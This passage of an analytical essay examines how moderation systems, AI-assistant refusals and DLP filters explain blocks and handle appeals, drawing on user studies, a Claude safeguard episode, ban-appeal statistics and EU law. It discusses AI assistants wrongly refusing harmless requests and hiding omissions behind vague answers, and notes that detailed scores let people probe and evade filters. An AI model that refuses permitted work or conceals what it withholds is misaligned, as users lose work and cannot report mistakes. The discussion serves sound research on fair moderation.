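For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Palestinians and Israelis, and asked ten Arab annotators to judge each one. About 60% of the annotators saw no violation of Facebook's standards, and 71% were of the opinion that the posts needed no moderation. Users supplied the posts themselves, so these figures don't give Facebook's error rate. But if the annotators were right, an explanation that made the removals seem fair would have increased users' trust in Facebook's moderation when they had reason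 to trust it less.

Magdy and colleagues also mention a 2024 report in which Facebook said it had banned posts containing the Arabic word "shahid" (usually translated as "martyr") and had lifted the ban, except for posts that broke its standards in other ways. If a filter gave that word a high weight, an additive explanation would list it first. That would probably make many users trust the filter less, and it would give them a specific rule to object to.

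### Reasons for removed posts

Most of the field evidence comes from Reddit, a site of user-run forums whose moderators often post a reason when they remove something. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million posts and found that the reasons often described a forum's norms, and that users who received one had lower odds of another removal. Whether a person or a bot gave the reason made no significant difference.

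The reasons given for removing a post may also affect other users who read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users of two large forums. Users who saw the reasons for other people's removals later posted more than similar users who had not.

These results fit the view that users learn the rules from the reasons they are given, but removals may also have dropped because some users learnt how to get around the rules. An experiment on Reddit, which showed users guidance while they were still writing their posts, found signs of a similar problem. According to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Reddit's automated moderation tool removed 34.9% fewer posts from users who had the guidance, and other users reported their posts 9.4% less often. Human moderators, however, removed about as many posts with the guidance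 as without it. Among users who submitted a post, those with guidance were 17.7% more likely to have one removed by a moderator. One plausible reason is that the guidance helped some users get unsuitable posts past the automated rules, which left moderators to catch them.

The wording and the sender of a reason may matter too. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. For each user they estimated the probability of three reactions:

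- *Self-censorship* means posting much less than before.
- *Resistance* means having an unusually high share of later posts removed.
- *Compliance* means doing neither.

Messages from bots had the best results. The average probability of compliance was 0.078 higher than after messages from a shared moderators' account, and 0.045 higher than after messages from a moderator's personal account. Self-censorship was also lower, by 0.085 and 0.072 respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take automated messages less personally. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of cases bots handle, since about 55% of their messages concerned problems with the user's account, such as its being too new, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. But the bots' advantage appeared for every type of violation, and it was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes.

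Longer messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Messages with more logical connectives, a sign of step-by-step reasoning, were associated with less resistance to removals for bad formatting but more resistance over account problems. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when the user has broken a clear rule and can correct the mistake. A DLP block over a card number resembles the formatting case, since the sender can delete the number. A refusal based on the suspected purpose of a request resembles it less, because the sender may have nothing to correct.

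This evidence is only correlational. Moderators may write longer messages to people who are already difficult, and the analysis lacks a group that received no reason. The measure of resistance also counts anyone whose posts are repeatedly removed, including people who tried to follow the rule but misunderstood it.

### Reasons for refusals by AI assistants

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of refusing a request. They gave 480 people in the United States eight requests each to make to a chatbot, and collected 3,840 ratings. Each request came with an assigned motive. For instance, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book, or someone looking for jokes to turn against a group of people.

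The chatbot gave one of five prepared responses. Besides a full answer, a bare refusal and a refusal with a reason, there was a refusal that offered related information, and a deliberately vague answer that didn't mention leaving anything out. These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

| Response | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
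| Vague answer | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with related information | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency rating by about a point and a half but reduced frustration by only about half a point, presumably because people still didn't get what they wanted.

The study didn't ask about trust directly, but it can show whether reasons helped people distinguish right refusals from wrong ones. Half of the participants had their harmless requests refused and their malicious ones answered, and for the other half it was the reverse. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much a reason helped in each case, but one can calculate it from their regression results:

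| Rating | Effect of adding a reason, harmless request | Effect of adding a reason, malicious request |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +1.50 | +1.55 |
| Satisfaction | +0.78 | +0.74 |
| Willingness to use again | +0.82 | +0.76 |
| Ethical appropriateness | +1.13 | +0.69 |
| Frustration | −0.61 | −0.46 |

Giving a reason improved the ratings of wrong refusals at least as much as those of right ones, as with explanation A in the earlier example. Ratings of ethical appropriateness improved more for wrong refusals, although the paper gives no margin of error for that comparison. Participants rated wrong refusals lower overall, so they noticed the mistakes, but the reasons didn't make them any better at noticing them.

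The study's design partly explains this result. The researchers prepared one set of responses for each request, whatever the motive, so the stated reason was the same whether the refusal was right or wrong. A reason specific to the person's situation might have done better. The participants were also playing a role, and none had lost real work to a refusal.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 deployed models. Most of the models usually gave moral reasons for refusing, describing the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong instead of citing the company's policy or their own limitations. In about 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the prompt and returned only an error.

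Every prompt in that test was harmful, so a moral reason was often accurate. After a false positive, giving the same reason accuses someone who has done nothing wrong. If a filter blocks a whole subject because its operator can't reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, citing the policy would be more accurate. A moral reason also doesn't show how a classifier scored the prompt, because the assistant writes it as ordinary text.

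### Empty and misleading reasons

Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) found in *Common sense or censorship* that referring people to the rules can lower their trust. They showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a profane or hateful post, followed by a notice that an employee or an algorithm had removed it. Some notices only said that the post broke the platform's rules, others added a link to the rules, and others named the offence as profanity or hate speech.

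When an algorithm had removed a profane post, the notices had these effects on seven-point scales, compared with a notice that gave no further information:

| Notice | Transparency | Fairness of the outcome | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the rules | +0.04 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Named offence | +0.41 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Only the values 0.41, 0.28 and 0.26 are statistically significant. Naming the offence made the decision seem more transparent, but people didn't find it fairer or trust the moderator more. The link left readers to find the relevant rule themselves, and it did worse than no explanation. It didn't reduce perceived fairness when the moderator was human, perhaps because people were more willing to give an employee the benefit of the doubt.

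Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment suggests that people notice when an explanation is obviously empty. It doesn't show how a wrongly blocked person would react, because the participants were bystanders and the posts were clearly profane or hateful.

People may be worse at noticing an omission that nobody mentions. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the vague answer hid the fact that the chatbot was withholding information, yet it was rated slightly more transparent than a refusal with a stated reason. Zheng and colleagues recommend such answers to keep users satisfied. This is poor advice for an operator that wants warranted trust, because a user who doesn't know something is missing can't look for it elsewhere or report a mistake.

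Trust can also depend on features of a system other than the reasons it gives. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 American adults. Some fact-checkers relied on evidence, some relied on features of the article, and some did not explain their method. Trust depended on how strongly the display triggered the belief that machines are accurate and objective. *When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022), which reports an experiment with 676 people, found that people trusted a moderation algorithm more when they could give it feedback, because this gave them a sense of control. That is a good reason to offer a feedback form, but the form could have the same effect even if the operator never read the responses. In Penn State's account of the research, Molina suggested that future work should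 help people understand AI as well as trust it.

### Additive explanations shown to reviewers

These studies of posts, refusals and fact-checks all used plain reasons or general descriptions of a method. A 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied additive contributions. In it, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, which included real financial transactions. In each review, the reviewer saw a model's risk score, decided whether the case was risky, and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. In most reviews, they also saw a bar chart of Shapley contributions and short written reasons based on it.

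The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they replaced missing features. None reliably made reviewers more accurate or faster on difficult cases, but several made them more confident. The largest effect multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. If 40% of reviewers would have reported strong confidence without an explanation, about 51% would with one.

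That effect came from the conditional version, which can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. The marginal version describes the model more directly because it fills in missing features without regard to the ones that stay. Its odds ratio was only 1.11, which could be due to chance. Reviewers' sense of clarity was also a poor guide to faithfulness. They were least likely to find the chart clear when it used a reference of zero, although that version did best on one of the researchers' tests of faithfulness.

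Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Another of their results also suggests this bias. As the error in the model's score increased, the odds that a reviewer would decide correctly fell by about four fifths, but the odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only about one fifth. This result covers all the reviews, with and without explanations, so the charts didn't necessarily cause the problem, though they didn't solve it either.

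Additive explanations can lower unwarranted trust when they reveal an obvious fault. Students trusted a classifier by Ribeiro and colleagues less after explanations showed that it was recognising wolves by the snow. A fraud analyst who sees a plausible list of account features has no such obvious sign of a fault, and neither does the sender of a single blocked message.

None of these experiments showed contributions to people whose own messages a filter had blocked, and the results for reviewers may not carry over to them. An analyst has no stake in the score and may welcome support for it, whereas a blocked sender wants the decision reversed and may look for faults in the list. The sender also knows things that the analyst doesn't, such as whether a 16-digit number is a payment card or an order reference. If the filter mistook an order reference for a card number, a contribution of 0.5 for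 "card number" would let the sender recognise the mistake immediately. A plain reason that named the card number would do so just as well, so a useful experiment would have to compare the two. It would also need to include known false positives and count how many of the people affected noticed the mistake.

### The case for telling people less

Operators have two main arguments for keeping explanations short. The first is that detail helps people probe a filter. Suppose an additive filter has ten detectors and reports its uncapped score each time. Someone could learn how much each item in a message contributes by removing one item at a time, which would take at most ten further attempts. If the filter reported only "blocked" or "allowed", most of those attempts would return the same answer and reveal little. A list of contributions would reveal how much every item contributes in a single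 attempt.

Magdy and colleagues report that some Arab users began to write in an old form of Arabic script without dots, which Facebook's software could not read. They did this without seeing any list of contributions, so secrecy didn't prevent evasion. They were also protesting against removals that they considered unjust. Better explanations might have made evasion easier, but might also have given these users a more direct way to object.

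The argument is stronger for some filters than for others. A person who tests thousands of prompts under several accounts gains much more from exact scores than someone who wants to send one email. An employer's DLP system can usually identify the sender and detect repeated attempts. Many of the people it blocks have made an honest mistake, and a detailed notice helps them correct it. A filter can also be useful when its rules are public, as SpamAssassin's are, although spammers can read those rules too.

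The second argument applies mainly to DLP. A notice that quotes a detected password creates another copy of it, which may then sit in an inbox, a log or a support ticket. Shortening the quotation only partly solves this. The scorer by Agyemang and colleagues cuts what it finds to 16 characters, which protects a long encryption key, but 16 characters are enough for a complete payment card number or many passwords. Naming the type of data and its position, for example "a card number in the second paragraph", is safer, and the sender loses almost no information because they already have the message. A list of contributions can follow the same rule, because its numbers are assigned to types of data and it doesn't need to quote the data.

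Neither argument justifies hiding that a filter has acted. Even a notice without details lets the sender ask someone about it, which they may not otherwise know to do.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked without notifying the users it affected, which tested the case for silence in practice. After protests, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that this would cause more false positives.

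The warning is consistent with the argument about probing. Once people can see when a safeguard acts, they can look for its limits, and the operator may have to make it broader to stop the same amount of misuse. The broader safeguard then interrupts more people with harmless requests. On this reasoning, a hidden safeguard could be more precise and interrupt fewer of them.

The protests show that hiding a safeguard can damage users' trust. A user who learns that one safeguard was hidden has a reason to wonder about others, and may start to doubt answers that no safeguard affected. The operator also loses information, because users can't report a false positive that they don't know about, so a hidden safeguard might seem more accurate than it is.

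In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer *fallbacks* on biology questions. A fallback is a switch to another model when a safety check stops the first one from answering. The reduction suggests that false positives under visible safeguards can fall over time. But the figure covers only biology and counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. It doesn't show how many of the remaining ones affect harmless questions, or whether dangerous questions now get through more often.

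The notice in Anthropic's apps and the policy category that developers receive still don't include a score or any contributions. A chemist who sees the category learns which policy was involved but not which part of the question mattered. The June change gave users notice of a decision without the detail that would help most with probing, and it provides no evidence about what would happen if Anthropic also published contributions.

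## What a blocked person needs in order to appeal

A sender whose message was blocked may care less about how the filter calculated the score than about getting somebody to reverse the decision. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that most studies treat explanation as a goal in itself, and would instead judge explanations in relation to people's right to contest the decision. Contesting a decision takes more than an account of the outcome, because people may also object to an organisation's reasons for building and using the system. Yurrita calls explanations that cover those reasons *process-centric*.

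On this view, even a perfectly faithful list of contributions can fail to give a blocked sender what they need to appeal. The decision it explains can still be wrong, and a sender can win an appeal without knowing any of the numbers. Defenders of additive explanations can reply that it is hard to dispute a decision without knowing what produced it. How much the list helps depends on what the sender wants to dispute.

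### A test card number

Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant why a shop's checkout page keeps rejecting a payment, and pastes in some code. The code contains the developer's email address and the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242, which the payments company Stripe publishes for testing and which can't be charged. The employer's DLP filter adds 0.50 for a card number and 0.10 for an email address, and blocks any prompt that scores 0.50 or more. This prompt scores 0.60, so the filter blocks it.

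The digits alone look genuine because they pass the checksum that real card numbers satisfy. The checksum doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. In this number every 4 becomes an 8, so the total is 8 × 2 + 8 × 8 = 80. The number has to pass because developers use it to test software that would otherwise reject it.

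The additive explanation, 0.60 = 0 + 0.50 + 0.10, is exact. It shows the developer that the card number adds 0.50 and that deleting the email address wouldn't help, since the prompt would still score 0.50. But the developer is arguing that the card number belongs to no customer, and the proof is in Stripe's documentation. A notice that gave the card number and its line number would have been almost as useful. The developer also needs someone who will look at the evidence and has the authority to let the prompt through.

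### Five grounds for an appeal

The test card is one of several kinds of mistake that a sender might want to dispute:

| Objection | Example | Does a list of contributions help? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector was wrong | The "card number" is an order number | Yes |
| The data are not sensitive | The card number is a test number | Partly |
| The rule does not apply | The rule covers outside services, but this assistant runs on the company's own servers | Only if the destination is a feature |
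| The filter missed the context | A fraud investigator has permission to send a real card number to the bank that issued it | Rarely |
| The rule is bad | The payments team can't do its work | No |

A list of what each detector added to the risk score helps most when a detector is wrong, because the sender can see which item it misidentified. For example, one in ten 16-digit strings passes the checksum for payment card numbers by chance, so a company with 16-digit order numbers would see many false positives.

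With an additive filter, a blocked person can also use the numbers to judge whether an objection is worth making. If the prompt also contained a private key that added 0.50 to the score, proving that the card number was fake would lower it from 1.10 to 0.60, and the filter would still block the prompt. The developer would have to deal with the key first. A notice that named only the detected items wouldn't show this.

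A sender who disputes a rule's scope needs to see its wording. A filter that ignores the destination gives the same list of contributions whether a prompt goes to an outside service or to the company's own assistant. The list may accurately describe a filter that somebody has attached to the wrong service.

The detector correctly flagged the fraud investigator's data as sensitive, but the filter had no access to the permission that makes sending them acceptable. A list of contributions covers only the features that the classifier has, so it leaves the permission out. The investigator can add it only if the appeal accepts new information.

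A blocked person who objects to the rule itself needs evidence about many messages. Suppose the filter blocks 400 of the payments team's prompts in a month, and 390 of them contain only test numbers. The explanation for each of those 390 blocks could be exact, but no single explanation would show how often the rule blocks prompts wrongly. The team would need the monthly count, and probably also the reason for the rule and the name of whoever can change it. Yurrita wants explanations to include this kind of information.

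In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) analysed how users wrote appeals against social media moderation decisions. The users objected to the decisions themselves, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. To show that a system is inconsistent, a user has to compare their message with similar messages that the system allowed, and an explanation of one message doesn't provide those.

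### Who reviews the appeal, and with what

An appeal that runs the same filter on the same prompt will return 0.60 again. Human reviews can have a similar weakness. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *User Appeals*, online services commonly review appeals with the same tools and structures as the original decision. Some design the appeal to imitate the first review as closely as possible, with little or no additional information. The association's reason is consistency, since a service whose two reviews often disagreed could repeatedly restore and revoke the same penalty.

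Consistency is valuable when the first decision followed a sensible rule, but it also repeats mistakes. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* addresses the risk of repeated mistakes. It asks companies to disclose whether someone who took no part in the original decision reviews the appeal, what role automation plays, and whether the user can submit additional information. It also asks whether the company gives reasons for the result. For the test card, additional information matters most, since a new reviewer who saw only the digits could easily make the same mistake.

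A list of contributions may be more useful to the reviewer than to the sender. A reviewer who also has the prompt, the matched text and the wording of the rule can use the list to find the detector that needs correcting. An operator that withholds contributions from senders because they could help people evade the filter can still show them to reviewers. But the reviewer should look at the developer's evidence before the score, because explanations made fraud reviewers more confident but not reliably more accurate.

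### Experiments on the right to appeal

Vaccaro and colleagues also ran a large online experiment to test whether different forms of appeal improved people's experience of automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the forms led people to rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

A later experiment on loans was more favourable to appeals. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge how a bank had refused a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. The researchers varied four things, which produced 24 versions of the story:

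- The bank did or did not explain the refusal.
- An employee did or did not check the cases about which the algorithm was unsure.
- Kim could not appeal, could submit new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again using the original information.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations made the information that Kim received seem fairer and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings, leaving aside variation due to the other factors. The possibility of an appeal made the process seem fairer and accounted for about 14%. Having an employee check uncertain cases had no detectable effect on either rating. Participants' ratings of the process predicted their overall judgement of fairness more strongly than their ratings of the information did, which supports the view that contesting matters more than explanation.

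Explanations did not make appeals more effective at improving the ratings, although one might expect an appeal to be worth more to somebody who knows the reasons. Participants were also not convinced that an appeal gave Kim much power. These are their average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Option after the refusal | Kim had a voice in the process | Kim had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
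| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| New information, same decision-maker | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New human reviewer, same information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

All six averages are negative. Neither type of appeal was clearly better for the fairness of the process. No version of the story offered both new information and a new reviewer.

Part of the improvement in procedural fairness came from the questionnaire itself. One of its seven questions was about whether the decision could be corrected, and an appeal had by far its largest effect on that question. This could also help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues, who measured different perceptions, found no benefit. The settings differ too. Participants in the loan study judged a stranger's case that they thought was close to the approval limit, so they had good reason to think a second look might help.

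Before the main experiment, Yurrita Semperena and colleagues ran a smaller survey that bears directly on lists of contributions. It compared five types of explanation, including an "input influence" explanation, which resembles such a list, and a counterfactual. These are the shares of participants who chose each one:

| Type of explanation | Best supports contesting the decision | Preferred overall |
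|---|---|---|
| Input influence | 21% | 16% |
| Counterfactual | 17% | 16% |
| Both together | 29% | 43% |
| Importance of each factor | 18% | 12% |
| Similar cases | 15% | 14% |

People clearly preferred having both, but only by a modest margin for contesting the decision. They may have preferred the combination simply because it contained more information. In the main experiment, 51 of the 134 participants who read an explanation asked for more information about the process or the algorithm, while 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand.

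Other research suggests what people want from the procedure. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops in which members of communities that had experienced problems with moderation proposed better representation and communication, and more compassion. In the loan study, 47 people wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with somebody. A text box is a simpler measure that may help. For *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 people in the United States to report inappropriate posts through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. People felt they had more of a voice if the form included a text box for their own words. Reporting someone else's post is different from appealing a decision about one's own, but the developer with the test card would need a text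 box too.

A text box for appeals is useless if nobody reads what blocked people write in it. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examined automated appeals by people who had lost content or accounts, including activists and sex educators, and found serious gaps in the procedures. The experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues measured perceptions, not whether appeals corrected more mistakes, so they can't settle whether better explanations would help such people.

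### Anthropic's figures for account bans

Companies do publish some results of real appeals. Anthropic (2026) reports 52,000 appeals against account bans and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025. For January to June 2026, Anthropic reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. Together with the figures that Anthropic (2025) gave for the previous half-year, they show a large change:

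| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals | Overturned as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.4% |

People appealed only about 3.5% of the bans in early 2026, and those who appeal differ from those who don't, so the share of bans that were mistakes may be neither 11% nor 0.4%. A spammer with many accounts may just open another, while someone who needs their account for work has a strong reason to appeal. Some wrongly banned users may also not appeal because they don't expect a fair review.

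Reviewers make mistakes as well. Consider two companies that each ban 1,000 accounts and receive 200 appeals:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 20 | 300 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 20 | 40 |
| Bans overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Overturned as a share of appeals | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful bans as a share of all bans | 2% | 30% |

Company A's reviewers recognise every mistake that reaches them, and company B's recognise half. Both companies publish the same rate, although company B makes 15 times as many mistakes.

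The appeal procedure can also change the share of appeals that succeed. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that deliberately makes appealing take more effort, to reduce moderators' workload. If the extra effort deters mainly people with weak cases, that share rises even though the bans are the same.

Anthropic's rate could therefore have risen because of more mistaken bans, better reviews, or a different mix of people and cases. Anthropic lists several grounds for a ban, including repeated violations of its usage policy and creating an account from an unsupported location. A mistake about location may be easier to prove than a mistake about the purpose of a conversation, and the totals don't separate the two. Anthropic may also have decided some appeals in a later period than the one in which users filed them. And a reversal doesn't always mean the ban was wrong, since a company can decide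 to give someone a second chance.

None of the three figures includes individual blocked prompts, such as a chemist's question that triggers a safety classifier but leaves the account open. Anthropic's help page offers banned users an appeal form, but they must log in to the banned account to reach it. It also gives an email address for people who dispute a warning. Members of an organisation whose access Anthropic has paused can request a review. The page offers no appeal against an individual block. To estimate how many blocks are wrong, a company would have to ask people to review a random sample, including blocks that nobody complained about.

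### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

EU law provides for both explanation and appeal of some automated decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

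The leading case on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

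The Court of Justice ruled that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their view on the decision and contest it. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

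The Court added that, for a profile like this one, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The Court also held that the company would have to explain any difference between the actual assessment and the one it had disclosed to her. An easily understood explanation of a different calculation would therefore not be enough.

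The judgment doesn't discuss lists of contributions. For a simple additive filter, a list with the threshold and the uncapped total would show how changes to the inputs affect the result, and it would be short enough for most people to follow. A list of Shapley values for an opaque classifier may not show this, and didn't for the both-needed and either-enough filters. An organisation that relied on such a list would be wise to add the results of rerunning the classifier with some inputs changed.

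Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, an organisation that makes this argument must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. Organisations that run filters could do the same voluntarily by letting an independent reviewer examine details they don't want to publish.

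Few blocked messages meet the conditions of Article 22. Having to reword a prompt or delete a card number is unlikely to count as a significant effect. An automatic ban from an account that somebody's income depends on might count. An automatic suspension from work after a high risk score might also count, unless a person makes the decision rather than merely approving the score.

The general right of access to personal data applies even when a decision has no significant effect on the person. The Court of Justice treated the credit profile Dun & Bradstreet generated as something the customer could request. So an employee in the EU could probably request a stored record of a blocked message and any risk score attached to their name, even if they have no right under Article 22 to contest the block.

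### Posts, prompts and employees under the newer EU laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people much more specific rights, but mainly for content that they share through online services. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If such a service removes a user's content, makes it less visible or suspends the user's account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

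- the facts on which the service relied,
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision,
- the legal provision or contract term concerned, and why the content violates it, and
- the ways to challenge the decision.

Article 20 adds a right to complain. It applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute users' content to the public. Most small companies are exempt. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and decisions on complaints may not be solely automated. Neither article requires a score or a list of contributions. For most of the five grounds of appeal, the contract term and the explanation of why the content violates it would be more useful.

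A social network that removes a post normally has duties under both articles. An employer that blocks an employee's email does not, because it isn't running a hosting service for the public. AI assistants are harder to classify. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA. Refusing to answer a private prompt doesn't remove anything the user has published or suspend the account, so it probably triggers neither duty.

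Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. As agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

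These high-risk systems are listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating employees' behaviour, but not systems for moderating posts or prompts. An ordinary DLP filter checks messages and doesn't evaluate employees. If people wrote all its patterns and weights, it may not even meet the Act's definition of an AI system. A tool that learns to rate each employee's risk of leaking data is much more likely to be on the list.

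It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). For systems in Annex III, it postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 (Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter.

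But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For Annex III systems, the postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027, so the exemption, read literally, covers any system that a private employer puts into use before then and doesn't significantly redesign later. An employee could cite Article 86 today, but the employer would have a strong argument that it does not yet owe an explanation.

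| Event | GDPR, Article 22 | DSA, Articles 17 and 20 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social network removes a post | Only if the effect is significant | Yes | No |
| An AI assistant declines one prompt | Very unlikely | Probably not | No |
| An AI company bans an account | Possibly | Depends on the features involved | No |
| An employer's filter blocks a message | Very unlikely | No | No |
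| An employer dismisses somebody because of an AI risk score | Only if no person really decides | No | In principle, but probably not yet |

### Overrides, forms and general notices at work

Employees whose messages a DLP filter blocks therefore depend mostly on what their employer offers. In the United States, Regulation B's duty to give reasons does not cover them. The most generous option is an *override*. In Microsoft's DLP for email and files, an administrator can let users send a blocked item anyway after they give a business reason or report a false positive. The developer with the test card could write "Stripe test number" and send the message within seconds, and the employer would have a record to review later.

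An override works well against accidents, which are common in DLP, but a person who intends to leak data can invent a reason, so employers may allow overrides only for less sensitive data. An override also changes only one decision, so the filter will block the next developer who pastes the same number. To correct the filter, somebody has to read the reasons people gave and add an exception for published test numbers.

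A form that goes to a reviewer is safer for serious data, but slower. The developer may wait a day for an answer the assistant could have given in a minute, and may use a personal account instead. The form suits the fraud investigator better, because a reviewer, unlike the filter, can verify that the investigator has permission to send a real card number.

A general notice, such as the standard message that Microsoft (2026) introduced for Copilot in July, gives the sender the least information for an appeal. Microsoft recommends that administrators prepare their help desks for questions, but its announcement doesn't mention an override or a form for false positives. If the notice doesn't identify the card number, the developer might delete the email address, try again and still not know what went wrong. The help desk would have to find the alert before anyone could discuss whether the number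 was real.

A useful notice about the test card could be short: "Line 14 appears to contain a payment card number, which company policy does not allow in prompts to outside AI services. If it is a test number, you can select 'Not a real card', and the security team will check your report." The notice doesn't need to list contributions to the risk score, because one detection was enough to block the message.

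Contributions become useful when no single item is enough to block a message. Suppose an additive filter blocks at 0.50 and adds 0.20 each for a customer name, an email address and a destination that the company has not approved. A message with all three gets a score of 0.60 and is blocked. A sender who sees the three contributions and the threshold can tell that one successful objection would lower the score to 0.40, and can choose the objection that is easiest to prove.
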